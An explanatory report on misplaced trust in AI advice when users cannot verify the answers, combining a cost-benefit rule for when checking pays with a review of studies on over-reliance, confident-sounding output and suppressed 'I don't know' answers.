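# Misplaced trust in AI advice on problems that users cannot check

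## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Misplaced trust in AI advice means expecting an AI system's answers to be better than they are. It matters more when the person asking cannot check the answer. A person who asks for a synonym can see at once whether the word fits, but may have no practical way to check an answer about a drug interaction, a tax rule or unfamiliar program code. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying misplaced trust in autopilots and alarms decades ago, and the problem now concerns anyone who asks a chatbot a question.

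Suppose an analyst has to forecast what her company will pay a supplier next quarter. The contract has a price-adjustment clause that refers to an index, a cap and an exception in an appendix, and she is not a lawyer. She pastes the contract into an AI system and asks how the clause affects the payment. Seconds later, it tells her in four clear paragraphs that the payment will fall by 4 percent. That may be right, or the system may have missed the exception, in which case the payment will not fall at all. The right answer and the wrong one would read equally well to her. She could ask the legal department and wait two days, or learn enough contract law to work through the clause herself, which would take more time than the forecast justifies.

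A software developer describes a similar problem in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use AI agents. The developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Reading every line did not mean they could check the code. Unlike the analyst, though, the developer could at least see whether the code ran.

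### Opaque problems, opaque models and open questions

In this report, a problem is opaque when the person asking cannot tell, with reasonable effort, whether an answer to it is right. Opacity depends on who is asking. For example, an analyst may be unable to check an answer about a contract clause that a contract lawyer could check in an hour of routine work.

A problem that users cannot check is different from an opaque model, which is an AI system whose inner workings people cannot read. Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* traces opacity to three sources. Companies and states keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their nature and scale.

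Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that a readable model mostly would not solve the analyst's problem. In their example, an AI system states that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Given only that statement, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it to confirm the answer, even though the model is no more readable than before. By contrast, a simple statistical model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list exactly how much weight each fact about the defendant carries, but a judge still cannot tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

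Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five of them, explanations let people and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation gave people a way to verify the answer. In three more, people and AI together also did better than either alone, but they did so with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. Because Fok and Weld were sorting published results, this is more a well-supported theory than a test of one.

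A path drawn through the maze proves that a route exists, but a failed path does not prove that there is no route. Similarly, the analyst can look up an exception that the reply quotes from the appendix, but she has to read the whole contract to check a reply that no exception applies.

Some questions have no single right answer to check. Suppose the analyst asks whether the company should renegotiate the clause and risk souring relations with a good supplier. A lawyer can inform that decision but cannot look up the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives relationship advice and career guidance as examples. It proposes judging reliance in such cases by outcomes, such as whether users reached their goals, measured days or weeks later if necessary. That is sensible, though good outcomes can follow bad advice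 by luck. These questions are also not always clearly separate from those with a single right answer. If the clause is badly drafted, two competent lawyers may read it differently, and the analyst is then asking an open question without knowing it.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people working with it.

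Researchers now call misuse over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and disuse under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. The analyst over-relies if she enters the 4 percent and the exception applies, and under-relies if she throws out a correct figure. Many papers, including *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), use a wider definition of over-reliance that also covers handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. The narrower definition has the advantage that experimenters can score over-reliance if they know the right answer, called the ground truth.

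Both errors are behaviours, but trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance means acting on the answer, which trust influences but does not fully determine. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and the analyst, with the forecast due at five o'clock, may use a figure she only half believes. Lee and See also explain that trust matters so much on opaque problems because it takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical.

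Users' attitudes to AI can differ from their behaviour, so surveys of how much they trust it do not prove that they over-rely on it or that they use it with care. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

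Checking, or verification, is any effort to find out whether an answer is right before acting on it. Oversight is review by a person who has the task and the power to correct an AI's output. The simplest measure of oversight is the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which the reviewer gives the right answer.

Two further terms describe ways people rely too much on machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The analyst shows it if her own rough sum showed no change in the payment but she discards that result when she sees the AI's 4 percent. Automation complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works. The analyst shows this if she stops opening the appendix after thirty good answers. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*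 (2010) found both problems in novices and experts. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks competing for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias led people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine had not flagged. The review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, but it covered an older generation of tools.

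### Why less reliance is not the aim

Lee and See open with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See recommend calibration, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than general distrust.

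Suppose the AI reads 90 out of 100 clauses correctly and the analyst, working alone, reads 60 correctly. If she accepts every answer, she gets 90 right and over-relies ten times. If she rejects every answer, she gets 60 right and never over-relies. Anyone who counted only accepted errors would therefore prefer that she reject everything. The best she could do is accept the 90 correct answers and use her own judgement on the other ten, which would bring her to 96 if she is as accurate on those as on the rest. But she would need to know which ten answers are wrong, and on an opaque problem she cannot tell.

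There is a subtler trap in counting accepted errors. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, considers an AI whose answers are right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. Score a partly right answer as half. Someone who always accepts then loses, on average,

0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

points per question, and the usual tally records this loss as over-reliance. Yet if working alone or checking would have cost more than it gained, accepting was the best choice on offer. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the value a person gives up compared with the best available choice, and in this example regret is zero. Fok and Weld draw a similar line between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether relying on it was a sensible policy.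 Over-reliance as defined above is outcome-graded. An accepted error shows that something went wrong, and it takes more evidence to show that the person chose badly.

### What changed when advice became fluent text

The older research dealt mainly with machines that did one job, such as autopilots, alarms and, later, programs that issued risk scores. Experimenters could show a person one recommendation, see whether the person took it, and compare the result with the truth. Language models do not fit this setup, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two differences. Their advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it comes in the same voice across many fields, including those where the user has no way to check it. For example, the analyst's AI system would write about heart medication in the same tone as it writes about contract clauses.

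The reviewer's job has also changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts checking a single prediction with judging long stretches of text or code that often have no single correct version. A user may keep two paragraphs of a reply, rewrite a third and absorb the framing of the whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that standard measures, such as how often people switch from their own answer to the AI's, cannot capture this partial reliance.

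Better models may not remove the difficulty. By late 2026 AI systems are very strong on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and less dependable on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call the difference a "growing chasm". In their group's first tests of whether leading AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is an early result on one kind of work, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. But it is hard to know how much to trust a tool whose reliability varies by task. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates more capable machines from less capable ones. A user who trusts AI equally on every task will be too wary of its arithmetic and too trusting of its strategic advice. The contract clause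 falls between easily verified and open-ended tasks. It has a right answer, but the analyst has no easy way to check it, so the AI's success on easily verified tasks gives her little evidence about this reply.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the outputs grow more convincing. The argument is reasonable, but errors also do less total damage as they become rarer, and which effect is larger has to be measured.

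### A chain of claims that need separate evidence

The worry about opaque problems is that people will stop checking answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, and will trust the answers because of how they read. This would weaken the human review that should catch errors. Colleagues would then see unchecked use with no visible harm and come to accept it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the general form of this process the normalisation of deviance.

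Each step sounds plausible, but together they are a hypothesis rather than a finding, and any step can fail. A person who cannot check an answer may distrust it or send it to a lawyer. A reviewer who knows that the author used AI may read more carefully. A firm may notice one bad payment and change its rules. Even if each of the four steps held in seven out of ten workplaces, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about one in four.

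Evidence about one step also tends to be treated as evidence about the next. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three steps that studies often run together: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, verifying it, and relying on it. People can suspect an answer and not verify it, or verify it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the paper's overview examine reliance, six examine verification, and two examine suspicion. An experiment that reports only that people accepted wrong answers doesn't show whether they never doubted the answers, doubted them but didn't check, or checked and found nothing wrong. These failures would need different remedies.

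Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis included, which is a weak basis for conclusions about lawyers or doctors. Biswas simulates how unchecked use spreads through a group, and presents the simulation as a way to find out which mechanisms would be sufficient for that spread, not as a forecast.

Reports from outside the laboratory are suggestive at best. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checks. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. Three language models labelled the reports and one of the researchers validated the labels, but reported incidents cannot show how often people rely on AI without anything going wrong. The researchers also acknowledge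 that documented harms from wrong language-model answers are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. That lack is a strong reason to measure the harm, but it is not evidence that the harm is common.

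## When checking an AI's answer seems not worth the cost

When people can barely judge an AI's answer, checking it often seems not worthwhile because the check would take a long time and would probably miss any error. Whether that is a good reason not to check depends on four quantities, and a short calculation shows how they combine.

### A rule for when checking pays

Let p be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and L the loss if the user acts on a wrong one. Let c be the cost of a check, which is mostly time, and d the chance that the check catches and corrects an error if there is one. A user who never checks loses L whenever the answer is wrong, which on average costs

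(1 − p) × L.

A user who checks pays c every time, and still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check fails to fix it. The average cost is then

c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L.

The second figure is lower than the first, so that checking pays, when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is what the check is worth: the chance of an error, times the chance of fixing it, times the loss avoided.

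Suppose the analyst has two clauses to read. The easy clause ties the payment to a published price index and states the cap in the same paragraph. The hard clause is the one with the exception in the appendix. The following numbers are purely illustrative, and amounts are in dollars.

| | Easy clause | Hard clause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is right (p) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance a check corrects an error (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
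| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of checking (c) | 60 | 150 |
| What a check is worth | 80 | 60 |
| Average loss from accepting unchecked | 100 | 300 |

She should check the easy clause, because she spends 60 to save an average of 80. Checking the hard clause would cost 150 and save an average of 60, so she does better to accept the AI's answer, even though accepting it costs her 300 on average, compared with 100 for the easy clause. The AI is three times as likely to misread the hard clause, but she is only a quarter as likely to correct a mistake, so checking saves less and costs more. With d at 0.2 and c at 150, checking hard clauses would save more than it cost only if the AI misread more than 37.5 percent of them.

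This result depends on d and c getting worse along with p. If the AI were less reliable on the hard clause but the analyst could check it as well as the easy one and at the same cost, a check would be worth 240 and cost 60. Lower reliability alone is a reason to check more. But with opaque problems, whatever makes the question hard for the AI often makes the answer hard for the user to check, too.

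### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares averages, so it suits a company that makes many small forecasts but not someone facing a single loss that they could not recover from, such as a patient deciding whether to stop taking a drug. That person has reason to spend more on a check than the formula allows.

It also assumes that checking never does harm, but the analyst might "correct" a right answer. Suppose she overturned one right answer in twenty on the hard clause, and each such mistake also cost 2,000. The average harm would be 0.85 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 85, which is more than the 60 she gains from the errors she fixes. She would then do better not to check hard clauses, even if checking were free.

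The person who spends time checking an answer may not bear the loss if it is wrong. If the analyst would feel only a tenth of the damage from a bad forecast, a check on the easy clause is worth 80 to her employer but only 8 to her, and it still takes her an hour. She may skip checks her employer would want, even if she misjudges nothing.

The rule also treats each answer separately. But a check can show how reliable the AI is on similar questions, which helps the user judge later answers to them. Checking a clause may therefore be worthwhile as part of a sample, even if it would not be worthwhile for that clause alone.

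The biggest omission is that the analyst has more than two options. She can ask a lawyer to review the hard clause. If the lawyer charges 200 and would correct 95 percent of errors, the review is worth 0.15 × 0.95 × 2,000 = 285, which is more than the fee, and her average total cost falls from 300 to 215. On the easy clause the same review is worth only 95, and she should check that one herself. She can also decline to act on the answer, for instance by giving a range in the forecast and marking the payment as unresolved. If the vagueness would cost the company 250, this is better than accepting the answer on the hard clause unchecked, but worse than asking the lawyer.

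Even when it isn't worth a user's effort to check an answer herself, she may do better to ask a lawyer or wait than to accept it. For someone with no lawyer to ask and a deadline that rules out waiting, though, accepting the answer may be the best option left.

### Hard to work through, or hard to judge

The formula condenses a cost-benefit account of over-reliance that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people engage with an AI's explanations selectively, depending on how difficult the task seems and what they stand to gain. They over-rely less when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the task alone.

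Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes of varying complexity with an AI's help. They found that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in the more complex mazes if the explanations made its answer easy to verify. This result may not extend to opaque problems. As Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) point out in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, a complex maze is hard only because it takes effort, and anyone who keeps going will find the one clear solution. Many real decisions, such as reading an ambiguous medical scan, are hard because several answers look plausible, even though they take no more effort than easy decisions.

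Zhang and colleagues tested this second kind of difficulty with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose which of five professions each person had, with a simple AI model's suggestion shown above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion. To measure difficulty, the researchers had participants label some biographies without AI help and recorded how much they agreed. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant saw five of these with AI help, mixed in with 14 that the AI got right.

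People agreed with the wrong suggestions much more often as the biographies got harder. The highlights reduced this agreement on easy biographies, but they helped less on harder ones and not at all on the hardest. In terms of the rule, the highlights seem to have raised d only where people could already tell what the answer was. Every biography took about the same effort to read, so the effort of checking can't easily explain the difference.

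The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of highlights on agreement with wrong suggestions did depend on difficulty (p = 0.039, where p is the measure of statistical significance, not the p of the rule). But the corresponding result for how often participants chose the right profession could have been chance (p = 0.118). The researchers also split the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, and found that highlights made no significant difference in any group to how much the AI's errors swayed people. A correct answer earned participants a bonus of only one penny, so L was small and hardly any careful check would have been worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from one task and one style of explanation.

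Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin that supports the same conclusion. Explanations of how much each factor contributed to the AI's prediction helped people rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. Together with Fok and Weld's tabulation of earlier experiments, this result makes it fairly likely that an explanation helps only when it gives people something they can judge.

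The analyst's clause can be hard to check because the exception is hard to find or hard to interpret. A quotation saves her the search if the exception is plainly worded but buried on page 40, but highlighting the words will not help her much if she has the exception in front of her and cannot tell whether it covers her supplier.

### Who checks, and what predicts it

The rule describes when checking is worth the effort, which may differ from when people actually check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed people making that choice. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

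Most of the 199 people behaved the same way on all six questions, with 82 opening ordinary websites every time and 63 never doing so. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to whether someone looked at a website, and neither did familiarity with the topic. People who expressed more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look, and people who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to.

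The results partly fit the rule. Participants could not see p, but they could guess at it, and those who guessed that the chatbot would struggle checked more. The all-or-nothing pattern fits less well, because if people had weighed each question separately, more of them should have checked some answers and not others. Money does not explain the checking either. The study paid £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy bonus of ten pence a question, which equals the hourly pay for about 29 seconds. Few checks are that quick, yet the largest group checked every time. Apparently, some people check out of habit or because they like to be right, and others have decided in advance that they don't need to.

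The link with trust calls for caution. The researchers asked about trust after participants had answered the questions, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors. Many people also dropped out when they learned that they had to install the tracking extension, and those who stayed may be unusual.

Participants who opened more websites were no more accurate. This is understandable because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer as its wrong one. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The accepted answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many web pages credit the elephants. A participant who checked the chatbot's "elephants" against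 such a page would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when d is low, but cannot show how often d is low in ordinary searches.

People who tended to consult other AI systems got more answers right. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they did this more than usual, so they may have done better because of the kind of people they are, not because they consulted a second AI.

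The time and money needed to check an answer also vary from person to person. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a lack of local reference sources can make looking something up slow and expensive. Most respondents still reported checking, and those who had run into unreliable or locally irrelevant answers were more likely to report it than those who had not (91.5 percent against 80.8 percent). People seem to check more when their estimate of p is lower, even where c is high. These figures are self-reported, though, and Yazan and colleagues recorded actual page visits because self-reports are unreliable.

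### Whether people hand over the hard tasks

People do bring hard tasks to AI, which matters if checking often stops being worth the effort as tasks get harder. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and a million requests that mostly came from businesses' own software, all from November 2025. From the same data, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the work tasks people bring to Claude need 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for work across the US economy.

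Claude succeeded less often on more complex tasks, but the drop was small among people chatting with it, from 70 percent on tasks that needed less than a high-school education to 66 percent on those at college level. The drop was larger in requests sent by software, from about 60 percent on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent on those that would take five hours or more. One possible reason is that people in a chat can notice a mistake and correct course, whereas each software request was a single exchange.

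In 45 percent of chats, users handed the task over to Claude instead of working through it together, and this share was about the same for simple and complex tasks. Users also gave Claude slightly more room to make its own decisions on complex tasks. They had a good reason to, since the estimated speedup was greater on harder tasks, at twelve times for college-level tasks and nine times for high-school-level ones.

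Claude judged its own success for these figures, so a convincing wrong answer could count as a success. Users chose which tasks to bring, and may have held back those they expected to fail. The success rates describe models from late 2025, and newer models do better on the same tasks, though Appel and colleagues note that users may respond by bringing harder ones. Most importantly, the data do not show whether anyone checked the results. A person can hand over a whole task and still go through the output line by line. Claude also estimated that users could have done 88 percent of the tasks without it, which suggests that many of these problems were ones the users were able to check. Someone who could have written a piece of code can usually read it, though perhaps not quickly.

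In a later edition, published in March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was 3 points on the same kind of task. The longer-term users were also less likely to hand over whole tasks. They may have learned to stay involved, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that delegation also differed greatly between products. To produce a blog post, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in its chat and desktop products, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code, a tool in which the AI carries out long tasks on its own. The posts were similar in kind, so difficulty alone cannot explain how much people delegate.

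The cost of checking also adds up when AI systems produce a lot of text. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Every hour of reading displaces other work, so c rises with the number of answers waiting, even if each answer is short and easy. Staff at Anthropic have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which let them choose what to look at instead of reading everything. Anthropic is an extreme case because it both makes the system and uses it very heavily, but the same problem arises in any workplace where AI output grows faster than the time people have to read it.

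### When it is reasonable to accept an unchecked answer

One might object that none of this is a problem, since people routinely accept advice they cannot check and would be foolish not to. Patients take the antibiotics their doctors prescribe without reading the clinical trials, and few people redo a calculator's long division by hand. If the analyst's AI system reads contracts better than she does, accepting its answers unchecked seems sensible.

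The objection is largely right. Under the rule, a check is worth little when p is very high or d is very low. Yazan and colleagues also found that participants who thought a question too difficult for the chatbot were better at avoiding its wrong answers, but they also rejected right ones. Over all six questions they did slightly worse than those who had more faith in it, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. Rejecting a right answer always leaves a person worse off, while rejecting a wrong answer helps only if they then find the right one. General trust in chatbots helped when the chatbot was right, hurt when it was wrong, and made no clear difference overall. If the chatbot had been right nineteen times out of twenty, the trusting participants would very probably have done better than the doubtful ones.

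But with the doctor and the calculator, people have good grounds for estimating p without judging the particular answer, and they may lack such grounds with an AI. Anyone can test a calculator on sums they already know, and a calculator that multiplies one pair of large numbers correctly will almost certainly do the same with the next pair. The patient can't test the doctor that way, so she relies on the doctor's training and licence, and on other doctors being able to recognise bad treatment and a regulator being able to act on it. These safeguards are imperfect, but they make it likely that someone will notice if a doctor is often wrong, even if the patient doesn't.

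The analyst needs similar grounds, and they have to concern questions like hers. Suppose she has checked the AI on many easy clauses and found it right 95 percent of the time. If she assumes the same figure for the hard clause, the lawyer's review seems to be worth 95, less than the fee of 200, so she accepts the AI's answer. But the true figure for the hard clause is 85 percent, which makes the review worth 285, and her mistake costs the company an average of 85 every time she repeats it. Her only error is her value for p. People can misjudge p for several reasons, including long experience with a tool.

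Her company could estimate p by having the lawyer review 50 of the AI's answers on hard clauses. If 43 were right, the best estimate would be 86 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 74 to 93 percent. That would not be conclusive, because the range includes 89 percent, which is about where the lawyer's review stops being worth its fee. It would still be a much better basis for the decision than a good impression of the tool. At 200 a clause, the 50 reviews would cost 10,000. A company that reads a thousand hard clauses a year could recover the money within a couple of months if the results led it to send those clauses to the lawyer. A person with one question about one contract can't do this and has to get an estimate of p from somewhere else.

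## How confident answers change what people think they know

Someone who asks an AI a single question about a contract can't tell whether the answer is right, and she has no record of how the AI did on similar contracts. If the answer is well written, sounds sure and gives reasons, she can easily take these features as signs that it is right. She has then judged whether the answer looks like good work, which is much easier than judging whether it is correct, and she may not notice that she has answered a different question.

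### What the look of an answer is worth

Judging by appearances often works with people. Suppose the analyst asks a colleague about the hard clause, and he reads such clauses correctly 85 percent of the time. When he is right, he answers without hesitation in 90 percent of cases. When he is wrong, he does so in only 40 percent, because he often senses that he is on weak ground. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unhesitating answer from him is right is

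(0.85 × 0.9) / (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4) ≈ 0.93.

Her colleague's manner is evidence about his answer, and she is right to raise her estimate from 85 to 93 percent. An AI system might also be right 85 percent of the time, but write smoothly in 98 percent of cases whether its answer is right or wrong. Smooth prose then leaves the chance that an answer is right at 85 percent. If she reads the AI's prose as she would read her colleague's manner, she becomes eight points more confident without justification. A cue is useful only to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or less often.

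People might expect stated confidence, more than any other cue, to show how reliable an answer is. In experiments with 301 people, the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues found a mismatch between how reliable people thought AI answers were and how reliable they actually were (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers pointed out that language models did not routinely add words showing how sure they were, so wrong answers could look as confident as right ones. Yazan and colleagues describe another study in which people who mainly used a chatbot were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of these people thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

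Friendliness can have a similar effect. In their own experiment on checking, Yazan and colleagues found that participants given a chatbot with a warm style agreed with wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one. Earlier results on warmth are mixed. One study found that it did not make people more willing to accept chatbots, while another found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. An AI's apparent competence may matter more than its apparent ability to feel. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which people's willingness to take an AI's advice was more closely linked to how knowledgeable or intelligent they thought it was than to whether they thought it could feel. The study could not show that these beliefs caused people to accept the advice.

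An explanation can help a user who can judge it, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong.

People may rely too much on advice simply because they know it comes from an AI. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions under uncertainty for real money. Those who knew that an AI had generated the advice relied on it too much, following it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often cost them money and also harmed third parties.

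But labelling advice as AI or human does not always affect how much people rely on it. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer a total of 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. All the advice came from a GPT model, but some students were told that it came from a human expert. Neither the label nor a written justification significantly changed how much weight students gave the advice. With 118 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and exam questions give people less contrary evidence to ignore than Klingbeil and colleagues' task did. Students also gave wrong advice about as much weight as right advice. Apparently they could not tell the two apart, as one would expect when people cannot check an answer.

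Withholding some AI advice can also change how readily people accept the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision, while the other got none on some of them. The researchers chose those decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so the missing advice gave no information about how good the rest was. Still, when some advice was withheld, people who considered themselves financially expert accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who did not tended to accept less. An AI that abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer might therefore reassure people who feel able to judge its advice and put off those who depend on it.

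### Finished work and fewer questions

Many AI systems now return formatted reports or working programs, which look more finished than a paragraph in a chat window. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined whether people question such work less. Anthropic had a Claude model search 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use, such as checking a fact or giving an example of what the user wants.

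In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for output such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

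These differences are small, and Anthropic could see only what people typed to Claude. It could not see whether a developer checked the code by running it or an analyst checked a draft by sending it to a colleague. This is a serious limit, because finished work is what people can take away and test elsewhere. The tasks also differ, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a law. Anthropic raises both possibilities and does not claim that polish caused the drop.

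Conversations in which people refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to its reasoning. Artifact conversations contained fewer challenges than others, even though they had more of this refining. If Anthropic had compared conversations with equal amounts of refining, the gap would probably have been somewhat wider. The sample covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it also leaves out anyone who took the first reply and left.

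### How "I don't know" disappeared

An AI answer that looks good can persuade people that it is right and also keep them from noticing that they don't know the answer themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. All participants saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and they could always decline to answer. Only some had access to an AI system.

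The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make something up. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants did not know which model they were using or how unreliable it was.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had recorded earlier. This time people without AI declined 44 percent and people with it declined 3 percent, the largest difference in the five experiments. In the other three, the researchers also paid some participants for accuracy. A correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining cost nothing. The figures below are percentages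 of all questions.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Second | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Third | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Third | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fourth | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fourth | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

(Marcoccia and colleagues number the first two experiments 1a and 1b, so the one they call the second is the third of the five.)

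Across the unpaid groups, people with AI got 9 percent of the questions right, compared with 27 percent for people without it. If participants had used the AI only for questions they would otherwise have declined, their number of right answers could not have fallen, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Their scores were close to the 6 to 11 percent they would have got by copying the AI. Of its 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) is correct under the paper's marking key, and a second (a white uniform with blue trim) is arguably correct.

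The second experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, though those with AI were right about a third as often.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, as AI answers do above the results in many search engines. People declined to answer just as rarely as when they had to ask for the AI's answer. The low rate therefore did not depend on people choosing to consult the AI, or on their being the sort of people who would.

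### What payment for accuracy changed

Marcoccia and colleagues expected payment to make people decline more often, with a weaker effect when an AI was available. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments. Payment had either no clear effect or a modest one, and the effect was about the same size with and without AI. In the third experiment, payment raised the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six points with it.

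Payment had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. When paid, they asked for its advice less often (in the third experiment, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. In the third and fourth experiments, accuracy improved only among people who had access to the AI, which suggests that they had become more willing to reject its answers. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere, so people could have improved by thinking harder or by using a search engine.

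Even so, the paid participants with AI in the third experiment lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. They got 16 percent right, declined 8 percent and got 76 percent wrong. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have done better than either group's average.

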